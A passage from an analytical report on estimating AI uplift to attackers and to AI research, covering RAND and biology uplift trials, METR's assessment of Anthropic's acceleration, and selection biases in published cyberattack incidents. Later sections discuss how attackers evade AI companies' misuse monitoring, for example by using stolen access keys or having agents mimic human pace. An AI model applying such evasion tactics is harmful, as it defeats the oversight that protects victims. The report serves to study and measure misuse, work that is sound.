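The remaining explanation is that published incidents are unusual cases. Suppose 1,000 people try to attack companies with AI and 1% of them succeed. That gives ten incidents, each of which may make the news. If RAND gave AI to 78 people with the same 1% chance of success, nearly half the time none of them would succeed. The trial and the incidents would then be consistent, because the trial reflects typical users and the incidents reflect the most successful ones. The follow-up can't test this explanation, because it doesn't show how many people try and fail. RAND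 has called for a shared database of AI misuse, which might help to show this.

The follow-up's results therefore best fit the explanation that agents made the main difference and newer models helped. They also suggest that the trial's result went out of date quickly. The finding that people with 2025 chatbots rarely completed a difficult attack may well be correct, but by April 2026 an attacker had no reason to work that way.

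### Biology has trials but hardly any incidents

Researchers have run more uplift studies in biology than in cybersecurity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven studies with human participants since 2023, nearly all on biological risks, though some were small or had no control group. Three of the eleven compare novices with AI to novices with only the internet. In the largest of these, Hong and colleagues had people carry out laboratory procedures modelled on the steps for making a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. The third is the small laboratory pilot at Los Alamos in the United States.

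| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory procedures over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without AI (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | One laboratory procedure over three days | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 without AI |

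The Los Alamos result is a ratio of 3, but with five people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. The other two studies used models of roughly the same generation, yet AI helped novices a great deal with problems on a screen in one and did not measurably help them finish the laboratory work in the other. Hong and colleagues did find signs of partial progress in the laboratory. The group with AI had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, much as RAND's novices gained most at the start of each chain.

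The models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, as in Tang and colleagues' contest. In cybersecurity, this makes an agent test a reasonable guide to what attackers could do, because an agent can carry out the attack itself. It is a worse guide in biology because someone still has to do the laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found little benefit.

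Gupta and colleagues' own study was much larger, with more than 500 participants, but it tested only planning. People with limited scientific training wrote attack plans, and experts graded them without knowing which ones had involved AI. To pass the study's threshold for uplift, AI had to improve both new and existing plans. It did so only for radiological weapons, and biology gave the least cause for concern. The people who revised their existing plans with AI also had a second day to work on them, and no group had a second day without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

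There is almost no data on the tempo of real incidents to compare with these results. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 plots in which someone apparently intended to release a biological agent. In 23 of them the plotters used one, and none caused 100 or more casualties. They use these figures to judge how often plots succeed, not how fast plotters work. With so few cases, even a doubling in the number of plots would take years to notice, and working out whether AI was responsible would take longer.

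## METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

RAND's trial had a proper baseline, but newer models had made its result out of date by the time it was published. In autumn 2026 METR tried a method closer to how investigators assess incidents. With access to Anthropic's internal records, it looked at how fast the company's researchers were working and judged how much of that speed came from AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup came from AI. Outsiders can partly check the estimate of the speedup, but they can't check how much of it came from AI because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion.

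### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

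METR measures pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that the best models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This baseline is better than any of the incidents had, because the earlier pace comes from the same company doing the same job. The estimate still depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The index also has no natural unit, so ten points gained in 2026 may have been easier or harder than ten points gained in 2024.

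The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding models Anthropic has not released raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Unreleased models give a more current picture, but they can distort the comparison if earlier models were dated by their release. Suppose Anthropic releases each model three months after finishing it. If the newest model is dated by when it was finished, 15 months of progress appear to have happened in the last 12, and the pace seems to rise by a quarter even though it did not change.

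With models from all developers included, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers someone can check. Lorica (2026) warns in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI progress sped up in 2024. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction and summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

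### From a faster pace to an uplift

The pace of 1.9 may overstate AI's uplift, because some of the increase might have happened anyway. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an uplift of about 1.6.

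| Pace compared with the earlier period | Uplift if AI caused 80% of the increase | Uplift if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

These figures leave out any speedup AI already provided in the earlier period, when coding assistants were common. If AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2, a further uplift of 1.6 would make progress about 1.9 times as fast as with no AI.

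### Compute, staff and better algorithms

Anthropic's computing power and staff were both growing before October 2025. Growth in either can explain a faster pace only if that growth sped up, since steady growth can explain only a steady pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to models' progress in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

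But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

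software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so AI accounts for 46% of the gain. If we count the compute first, it multiplies progress by 1.37, which leaves 63% of the gain for AI. Each input makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to split the gain between them.

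The extra compute is also hard to treat as a cause separate from AI. By Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic would have bought it because AI had made the researchers faster. Without AI, Anthropic would not have bought it, so on the usual definition of uplift the whole increase is due to AI. Tadepalli's split would matter for uplift only if Anthropic would have bought the compute anyway. The split is more useful for deciding what to regulate, since a government can restrict research compute.

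Extra staff seem a less likely explanation. METR had the headcount data, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the human workforce as still growing at about its old rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Better algorithms are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because AI is supposed to speed up finding them. Knowing that an algorithm caused the progress doesn't tell us whether people would have found it just as soon on their own. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have simply got a training method working a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get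 better at working through problems. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024, but had one of similar size in late 2025.

METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI explains most of why the pace is still high. The public data aren't enough to show whether that's right. OpenAI's pace stayed high after its jump, so a new training method would produce a lasting increase. One might expect AI assistance that keeps improving to raise the pace further, whereas nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the jump (the data are sparse). But Cotra points out that the next improvement is always harder to find, so researchers would need more and more help from AI just to hold a faster pace, which means a straight line fits both explanations.

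### What Anthropic redacted

METR may have evidence that answers these objections. It was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing what it removed as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

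According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. Even the full records might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

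The public version of an earlier Anthropic document left out details from the private version. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

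The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

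Researchers are only one input to Anthropic's progress, so the uplift to their productivity differs from the uplift to progress. By Greenblatt's formula, if compute stayed the same, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

Cotra's estimate is much higher. Because some progress comes from training compute, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. If experiments need labour and compute equally, the labour uplift is the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises it to perhaps 10. Cotra calls this very uncertain but notes that it fits the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

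So the same doubling could mean that researchers are 3.5 or 10 times as productive, depending on the assumptions. The agreement with the staff's own figure is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

### Eight times as much code

Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. The comparison is observational because the baseline is output from those earlier years, not from a group assigned to work without AI.

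Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the conclusion, worked out what this implies about research. Coding is only part of the job. If it used to take up a share β of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^β

If researchers spend half their time on coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa found that this hardly changes if code can replace other work, or if each is useless without the other. Researchers who needed little extra code would have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions.

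That range understates the uncertainty because it fixes β, the share of time researchers used to spend coding, at one half. The uplift would be 1.9 if that share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

The line count is also a poor guide to effort, as it was for VoidLink's 88,000 lines, because AI can inflate it. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, those who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents, which would not have been worth writing by hand.

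Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so the later growth probably has other causes. This is a fair argument about wordiness, but it doesn't account for code that people write only because it has become easy.

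Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Putting that into Greenblatt's formula gives progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.6 that follows from METR's central figures. Both calculations rely on so many guesses that the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR has also run randomised trials with software developers. The first used data from February to June 2025, when models were much weaker. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speed ratio of 0.84. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated the ratio by a factor of roughly 1.4.

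Applying the same correction to the Anthropic staff's figure of 12 would leave more than 8, but there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size. It might be smaller for people who use agents all day, or much larger when the claimed effect is large.

Later surveys have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. In METR's own survey, published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that their speed had changed by a median factor of 3, but that the value of their work had changed by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

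METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when the trial measured a slowdown. However, the survey respondents were not the people in the trial, and they estimated value rather than time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

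In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, appear below as speed ratios.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Speed ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
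| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than this. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation further. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

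Leaving out a few tasks can hide most of the uplift from AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. The full list takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, an uplift of about 1.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial shows no uplift.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers remove before METR assigns anything. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those. Agents made the timing unreliable too, because people worked on something else while they waited. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

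People who get the most from AI are the least willing to join a trial that takes it away, so the trial probably understates the typical uplift. Published incidents are biased upward because they favour the most successful attackers.

METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back tasks that AI does best. But the 1.8x figure only compares the two models. Calculating the uplift over no AI would also require knowing how much Opus 4.6 speeds up the work, and measuring that would again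 require people who are willing to work without AI.

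## What biases estimates from incident speed

Unlike METR's second trial, published incidents probably overstate the typical uplift, because investigators are more likely to notice and write up unusually fast attacks. If AI typically doubles attackers' speed but only the 5% of cases with the largest gains become public, the average speed-up in the public cases will be about 16-fold. Some of the largest gains may still be missing, because careful attackers leave few traces. Even an accurate speed estimate would not measure how much harm AI adds, which also depends on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

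### The cases side by side

| Case | Indicator | Implied baseline | Evidence of AI use | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoidLink, the Linux malware | Working program a week after the plan | 20 to 30 weeks for three teams | Leaked files from an AI code editor | Upload to VirusTotal, then an open server folder | Disputed: Talos reports victims, Check Point saw none |
| FunkSec and the 405 AI-linked files | Seven builds in six days | An unstated, slower human pace | Build pace, code comments and the gang's own posts | Public malware collections and customers' telemetry | Partly known: 12 files reached customers, and the gang listed its own victims |
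| GTG-1002, the espionage campaign | Request rate and AI's share of the work | Human hackers, with no times measured | Anthropic's records of requests | Anthropic's monitoring | A handful of break-ins, damage unknown |
| FortiGate break-ins | Over 600 devices in 39 days | A "larger and more skilled team" | AI-written plans and scripts | Files on an open server | Some networks entered, no ransomware reported |
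| Anthropic's banned accounts | Risk scores, and judgments of speed, scale and depth | The previous six months, or the labour such work used to take | Anthropic's records of requests | Automated filters and investigators | Mostly unknown |
| Industry averages | Time to exploit and breakout time | Earlier years | None for most cases | Clients and customers of security companies | Break-ins confirmed, losses mostly unpublished |

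None of the baselines comes from the same attackers working without AI. VoidLink's baseline is a number in its plan, while the FortiGate attacker's is only a phrase about a bigger team. The banned accounts and the industry averages have earlier figures for comparison, but the earlier attackers were largely different people, and some of them already had AI.

Sources with good evidence of AI use also rarely have good evidence about the outcome. Anthropic knew which requests went to Claude but usually didn't know what happened next. CrowdStrike and Mandiant investigate what happened on victims' machines, but their averages don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

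### How selection turns a speed-up of 2 into 16

A simple model shows how large the selection effect could be. Suppose the true speed-ups of attackers who use AI follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2, so that their natural logarithms form a bell curve, and suppose that curve has a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of attackers then have a speed-up between 0.7 and 5.4, and about a quarter gain nothing or get slower.

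Now suppose that only the twentieth with the largest speed-ups become public.

1. The top 5% of a bell curve starts 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. On the logarithmic scale that is 0.693 + 1.645 = 2.338, so the smallest speed-up that becomes public is e^2.338, or about 10.
2. The average position within the top 5% is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.645, divided by 0.05. That gives 0.1031 / 0.05, or about 2.063 standard deviations above the centre.
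3. The average logarithm of the public speed-ups is therefore 0.693 + 2.063 = 2.756.
4. Converting back gives e^2.756, or about 16. This is the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios.

Selection has multiplied the median speed-up by e^2.063, or about 7.9, a factor that is the same whatever the median is. Even if the typical attacker gained nothing from AI, the public cases would show an average speed-up of about 8. Impressive cases are therefore compatible with AI making no difference to most of the people who use it.

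The factor depends on how strict the selection is and how much attackers vary. The table gives the geometric mean of the public cases when the true median is 2.

| Cases that become public | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 |
| Largest fifth of speed-ups | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Largest twentieth | 5.6 | 16 |
| Largest hundredth | 7.6 | 29 |

Nobody knows which row or column applies to real attacks, so we can't tell which factor to divide a published figure by. The model also assumes that companies select on speed alone, which they rarely do. Unit 42 did so explicitly when it reported the fastest quarter of intrusions, but Anthropic chose its September cases for being notable and novel. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favoured heavy users. If half the public cases came from the top twentieth and the other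 half were ordinary, the geometric mean would be about 5.6.

The model assumes that investigators measure each speed-up correctly, but the baseline is a guess, and selecting the highest ratios also selects the cases where the guess was too long. Suppose true speed-ups vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, and errors in the baseline bring the total spread up to 1. The public cases still appear to average 16, but their true average is about 3.4. The typical baseline error would then be a factor of about 2.4, no larger than the gap METR found between its staff's time estimates and a model's. VoidLink's 30-week plan could easily be an error of this kind.

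When analysts label a group as AI-assisted because it is fast, as Unit 42 did with FunkSec, they also select for speed before anyone decides what to publish.

### Attackers who leave few traces

Investigators learned how VoidLink's developer and the FortiGate attacker had used AI because both left files on servers that anyone could access. Sysdig had already suspected from the VoidLink program alone that AI was involved, so Check Point Research slightly overstates the case when it describes AI's role as invisible until the developer's mistake. But Sysdig could not have worked out from the program when the developer started or what the plan was, so without the exposed files there would have been no speed ratio for VoidLink.

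AI may make such mistakes more informative. Check Point Research notes that AI-written documentation is typically thorough and that many of VoidLink's files had dates. A programmer working alone would seldom write weekly progress reports. Check Point Research ends the article by asking how many other sophisticated malware projects used AI but left no traces.

Estimates from incident speed may be biased because attackers who avoid mistakes probably differ from those who make them. In an invented example, 95 careless attackers each have a speed-up of 2 and five careful ones each have a speed-up of 20. If one in ten careless attackers exposes their files, but only one in a hundred careful ones does, investigators will see 190 careless cases for every careful one, when the true ratio is 19 to one. They would conclude that a speed-up of 20 hardly ever happens.

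This example assumes that careful attackers gain the most, which may be wrong. Check Point thinks that the most capable attackers combine expertise with a disciplined way of directing AI, and that they leave far fewer traces on criminal forums. Their gains would then be large but unseen. But experts have less to gain because they could do more of the work themselves, and RAND's trial found slightly larger effects for novices, though chance could explain the difference. Hidden attacks may do more damage than visible ones without getting a larger speed-up from AI.

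Published cases can overstate what a typical attacker gains from AI, because fast cases are more likely to be published. They can also miss the attackers who gain the most, because some cases stay hidden, and this omission doesn't cancel out the bias toward fast cases.

Check Point advises analysts to assume AI involvement by default, even without visible signs of it. This is reasonable for defenders, who lose little by being wrong, but it would make uplift harder to estimate, because an analyst who counts every new program as AI-assisted has no unassisted programs left for comparison.

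Even an AI company's records can miss attackers who hide behind someone else's account. One of the hacktivists in Anthropic's September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, which mixed the campaign's traffic with the real owners' traffic. Anthropic caught this one, but others who did the same may still look like ordinary customers.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about AI-assisted attacks, argues that investigators may soon see less. It rates AI companies' usage logs as the clearest source, but expects attackers to stop using those companies' services if openly available models they can run themselves become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on commercial models become too restrictive, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. Traces on victims' machines could also become less useful as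 AI gets better at hiding its tracks. The essay adds that attackers could fake the behaviour that investigators associate with people or with AI. If an agent deliberately worked at a human pace, investigators could not use tempo to tell that AI was involved.

The main evidence against an early loss of visibility is that self-hosted models worked badly for criminals in early 2026. Check Point found forum members quoting costs of $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". But some forum members were installing models from 2023, so their complaints understate what open models could do by early 2026. Check Point also describes most of these users as unsophisticated.

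The third condition seems the most likely to hold. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used weaker models to break into companies and governments. Once open models match those weaker ones, many attackers won't need a service that keeps records, although state-backed groups may still want the best model available.

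The essay predicts that investigators will collect more data as AI-assisted attacks become common, even if the most advanced attacks get harder to detect. The number of known cases could therefore rise while the share of attacks that becomes known falls, and the trend in published incidents would then be a poor measure of the trend in uplift. That share is probably already low. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

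### Which way the confounders push

Factors other than AI affect the speed of an incident, even when investigators can see the whole case. Prior skill can bias the estimate up or down, depending on whose skill the baseline assumes. Check Point Research's first analysis of VoidLink judged its developers to be experts. Suppose an expert would have needed 10 weeks without AI, an average team would have needed 30, and the job took 5 weeks with AI. Using the average team as the baseline gives an estimated uplift of 6, but the expert's true uplift is 2. If the developer was instead a novice who would have needed 90 weeks, the true uplift is 18, so the same estimate is too low.

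Reused code inflates the estimate when the baseline assumes that the attacker writes everything from scratch. VoidLink's developer started from an existing codebase, and GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attacker relied heavily on free hacking tools. They could have used all of this without AI. If a job would take 50 days from scratch but ready-made code covers 60% of it, the fair baseline is 20 days. Finishing in 10 days with AI is an uplift of 2, not 5. But subtracting all the reused code would underestimate the uplift if AI helped the attacker find, understand or combine it.

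Improvements in ordinary tools inflate estimates of AI uplift that rely on comparisons with earlier years. If attackers are now three times as fast as in 2021, but a new scanner makes everyone twice as fast, only a factor of 1.5 remains for AI. Separating the two effects is getting harder because some tools now have AI built in. Anthropic says publicly available agent frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 used. An attacker who downloads one benefits from both AI and someone else's programming.

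More attackers cause more incidents, which can look like greater output per attacker. They also make speed records more extreme. If attackers' speeds have the log-normal spread used above, the fastest of 1,000 attackers will typically be about twice as fast as the fastest of 100. CrowdStrike's fastest breakout, at 27 seconds, could therefore be quicker than earlier records simply because more people were trying. But average speed may fall, because newcomers are usually slower. This can happen even if AI has made every experienced attacker faster. And if these newcomers could not have attacked anyone without AI, their arrival is itself uplift, even if it lowers the average speed.

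Weak defences push the estimate up, as they probably did for the FortiGate attacker, and stronger defences push it down. If AI halves the time an attack takes but better defences double it, the attack takes as long as before and the data don't show the uplift of 2. This downward bias could grow, because defenders are adopting AI as well.

These errors multiply. If prior skill, reused code and better tools each inflate a ratio by a factor of 1.5, together they inflate it by about 3.4, and a measured speed-up of 7 represents a true uplift of about 2. VoidLink's uncertain start date and changes in the mix of cases behind an industry average could each add a larger error than any of these three.

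Most of the confounders in the published cases push the estimate up. The main exceptions involve novices, who may never have succeeded without AI, and well-defended targets, where a faster attacker may still fail.

### What the reporters have to gain

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. A security vendor benefits most from finding that AI makes attackers more dangerous and that its own products stop them. Palo Alto Networks says in the announcement of its incident report, reprinted by KBI.Media, that AI is speeding up attacks. Its Unit 42 team concludes in a malware study that AI-made malware does not evade detection, and says twice that the company's customers are better protected.

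Both statements may be true, but the vendor has an incentive to give high estimates of attackers' speed and low estimates of their success against its own customers. Some of the company's own staff are more restrained. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, says in an interview published by Unit 42 that AI-assisted attacks do not yet require organisations to redesign their defences.

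Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating as well. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some researchers saw the GTG-1002 report as marketing that inflates what AI can do. The security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", heise online reported. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models, according to The Stack.

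Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how much Claude helped attackers. An account of spies using Claude makes the model look capable, but it also embarrasses the company and gives governments a reason to restrict it. Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing such models and answered that defenders need the same abilities, which is also an argument for selling Claude to defenders. The company has less reason to exaggerate what attackers did with its newest models, because it benefits from reporting that the safeguards worked.

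Sceptics have interests too. When LeCun made that accusation, he worked at Meta, which had released open models that stricter regulation could have affected. Security experts can also win attention by debunking a famous report, as a company can by publishing one.

None of these motives shows that a claim is false, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that outsiders can check and to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented stolen credentials that did not work. Anthropic published technical traces for several of the cases in its September report, including internet addresses that other defenders can look for, so a social media user quoted in The National (2026) was too sweeping in dismissing the report as "more stuff that cannot be verified". It had published no such traces with the GTG-1002 report. Traces can only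 confirm that an attack took place, so Anthropic's judgment of how much Claude contributed still rests on records that only the company can read.

### Why ten times the speed need not mean ten times the harm

Suppose someone removed all these biases and established that AI lets attackers build malware ten times as fast. The effect on harm would still be unclear. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

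annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Building malware faster mainly increases the number of attempts, and only to the extent that building takes up the attacker's time. If a campaign takes 100 days, 10 of them spent building the malware, a tenfold speed-up in building cuts the total to 91 days, and the attacker can run about 10% more campaigns a year. Even if building takes 90 of the 100 days, the total falls to 19 days and the number of campaigns rises only about fivefold. The effect is smaller still if the attacker uses the same malware against many victims.

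In Murray and colleagues' model, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance, its overall chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Raising one step to 95% increases that to only 39%. But if one step had a 10% chance and AI raised it to 50%, the attack would succeed five times as often. AI therefore raises the chance of success most when it helps with the step most likely to fail, which need not be the step it speeds up most.

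Faster building could also raise harm by more than the number of attempts implies, if the difficulty of writing malware was keeping people out. The four factors then change together. If AI adds 100 newcomers to 100 existing attackers, and everyone makes the same number of attempts but newcomers succeed half as often, successful attacks rise by 50%. Harm rises by less than 50% if the newcomers choose smaller victims.

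Murray and colleagues applied the model to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They used past incidents and expert advice to estimate each factor's value without AI, then estimated how much AI would change it. The AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of them. This suggests that building speed is a poor guide to harm, since it mostly affects the number of attempts.

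Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their estimates. Nine human experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five different experts. In the scenario that both estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The low weight on attempts comes partly from the model's assumption that attackers lack the infrastructure for more attempts and would risk attracting the police. GTG-1002, which worked on about 30 targets with a few human decisions for each, suggests that AI agents may have loosened at least some of these limits. The calculation also leaves out how defenders respond.

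The division into factors is useful even if the numbers are wrong, because it shows what each type of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | Factor it informs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Development speed (VoidLink) | Attempts, and the number of actors if the developer could not have built it alone | Whether building was the bottleneck |
| Iteration cadence (FunkSec) | Success, if new builds get past antivirus software | Whether the builds differ in any way that matters |
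| Request rate and AI's share (GTG-1002) | Attempts per actor | How many targets the group could have handled without AI |
| Number of victims (FortiGate) | Attempts and success multiplied together | Which of the two AI changed |
| Banned accounts | Number of actors, at one company | Attackers who use other models |
| Breakout time | Success, through the time defenders have to react | Whether the attackers used AI |
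| RAND's randomised trial | Success at set steps, with a measured baseline | Real attackers and live defenders |
| RAND's agent test | Success at set steps, and perhaps the number of people capable of them | Whether those people would attack anyone |

None of this evidence directly measures damage per success, which requires reports of what happened to victims, such as the count of organisations whose files the FortiBleed group encrypted. Murray and colleagues expect rare catastrophes to make up a large part of total damage. If they are right, a few dozen published incidents could represent the typical attack well and still give a badly wrong estimate of average damage.

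## Data and study designs that would allow a measurement

Researchers have measured the effect of AI on at least one real operation fairly well. A Russian-linked propaganda site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it started using a language model, and the researchers had nearly everything it posted before and after the change. Nobody has published a comparable record for a cyberattack. To measure the effect there, researchers would have to combine data that AI companies, security companies and victims now hold separately, and then find a baseline for comparison. Even with good records and no bias, a study would need dozens of incidents to detect a doubling of speed.

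### A minimum record for each incident

| Item | Who is likely to hold it | What stops them sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| When work began | The attacker, and sometimes an AI company or code-hosting service | Attackers hide it, and companies protect customers' data |
| When the attacker adopted AI, and which model | AI companies | Privacy, and fear of revealing how they detect misuse |
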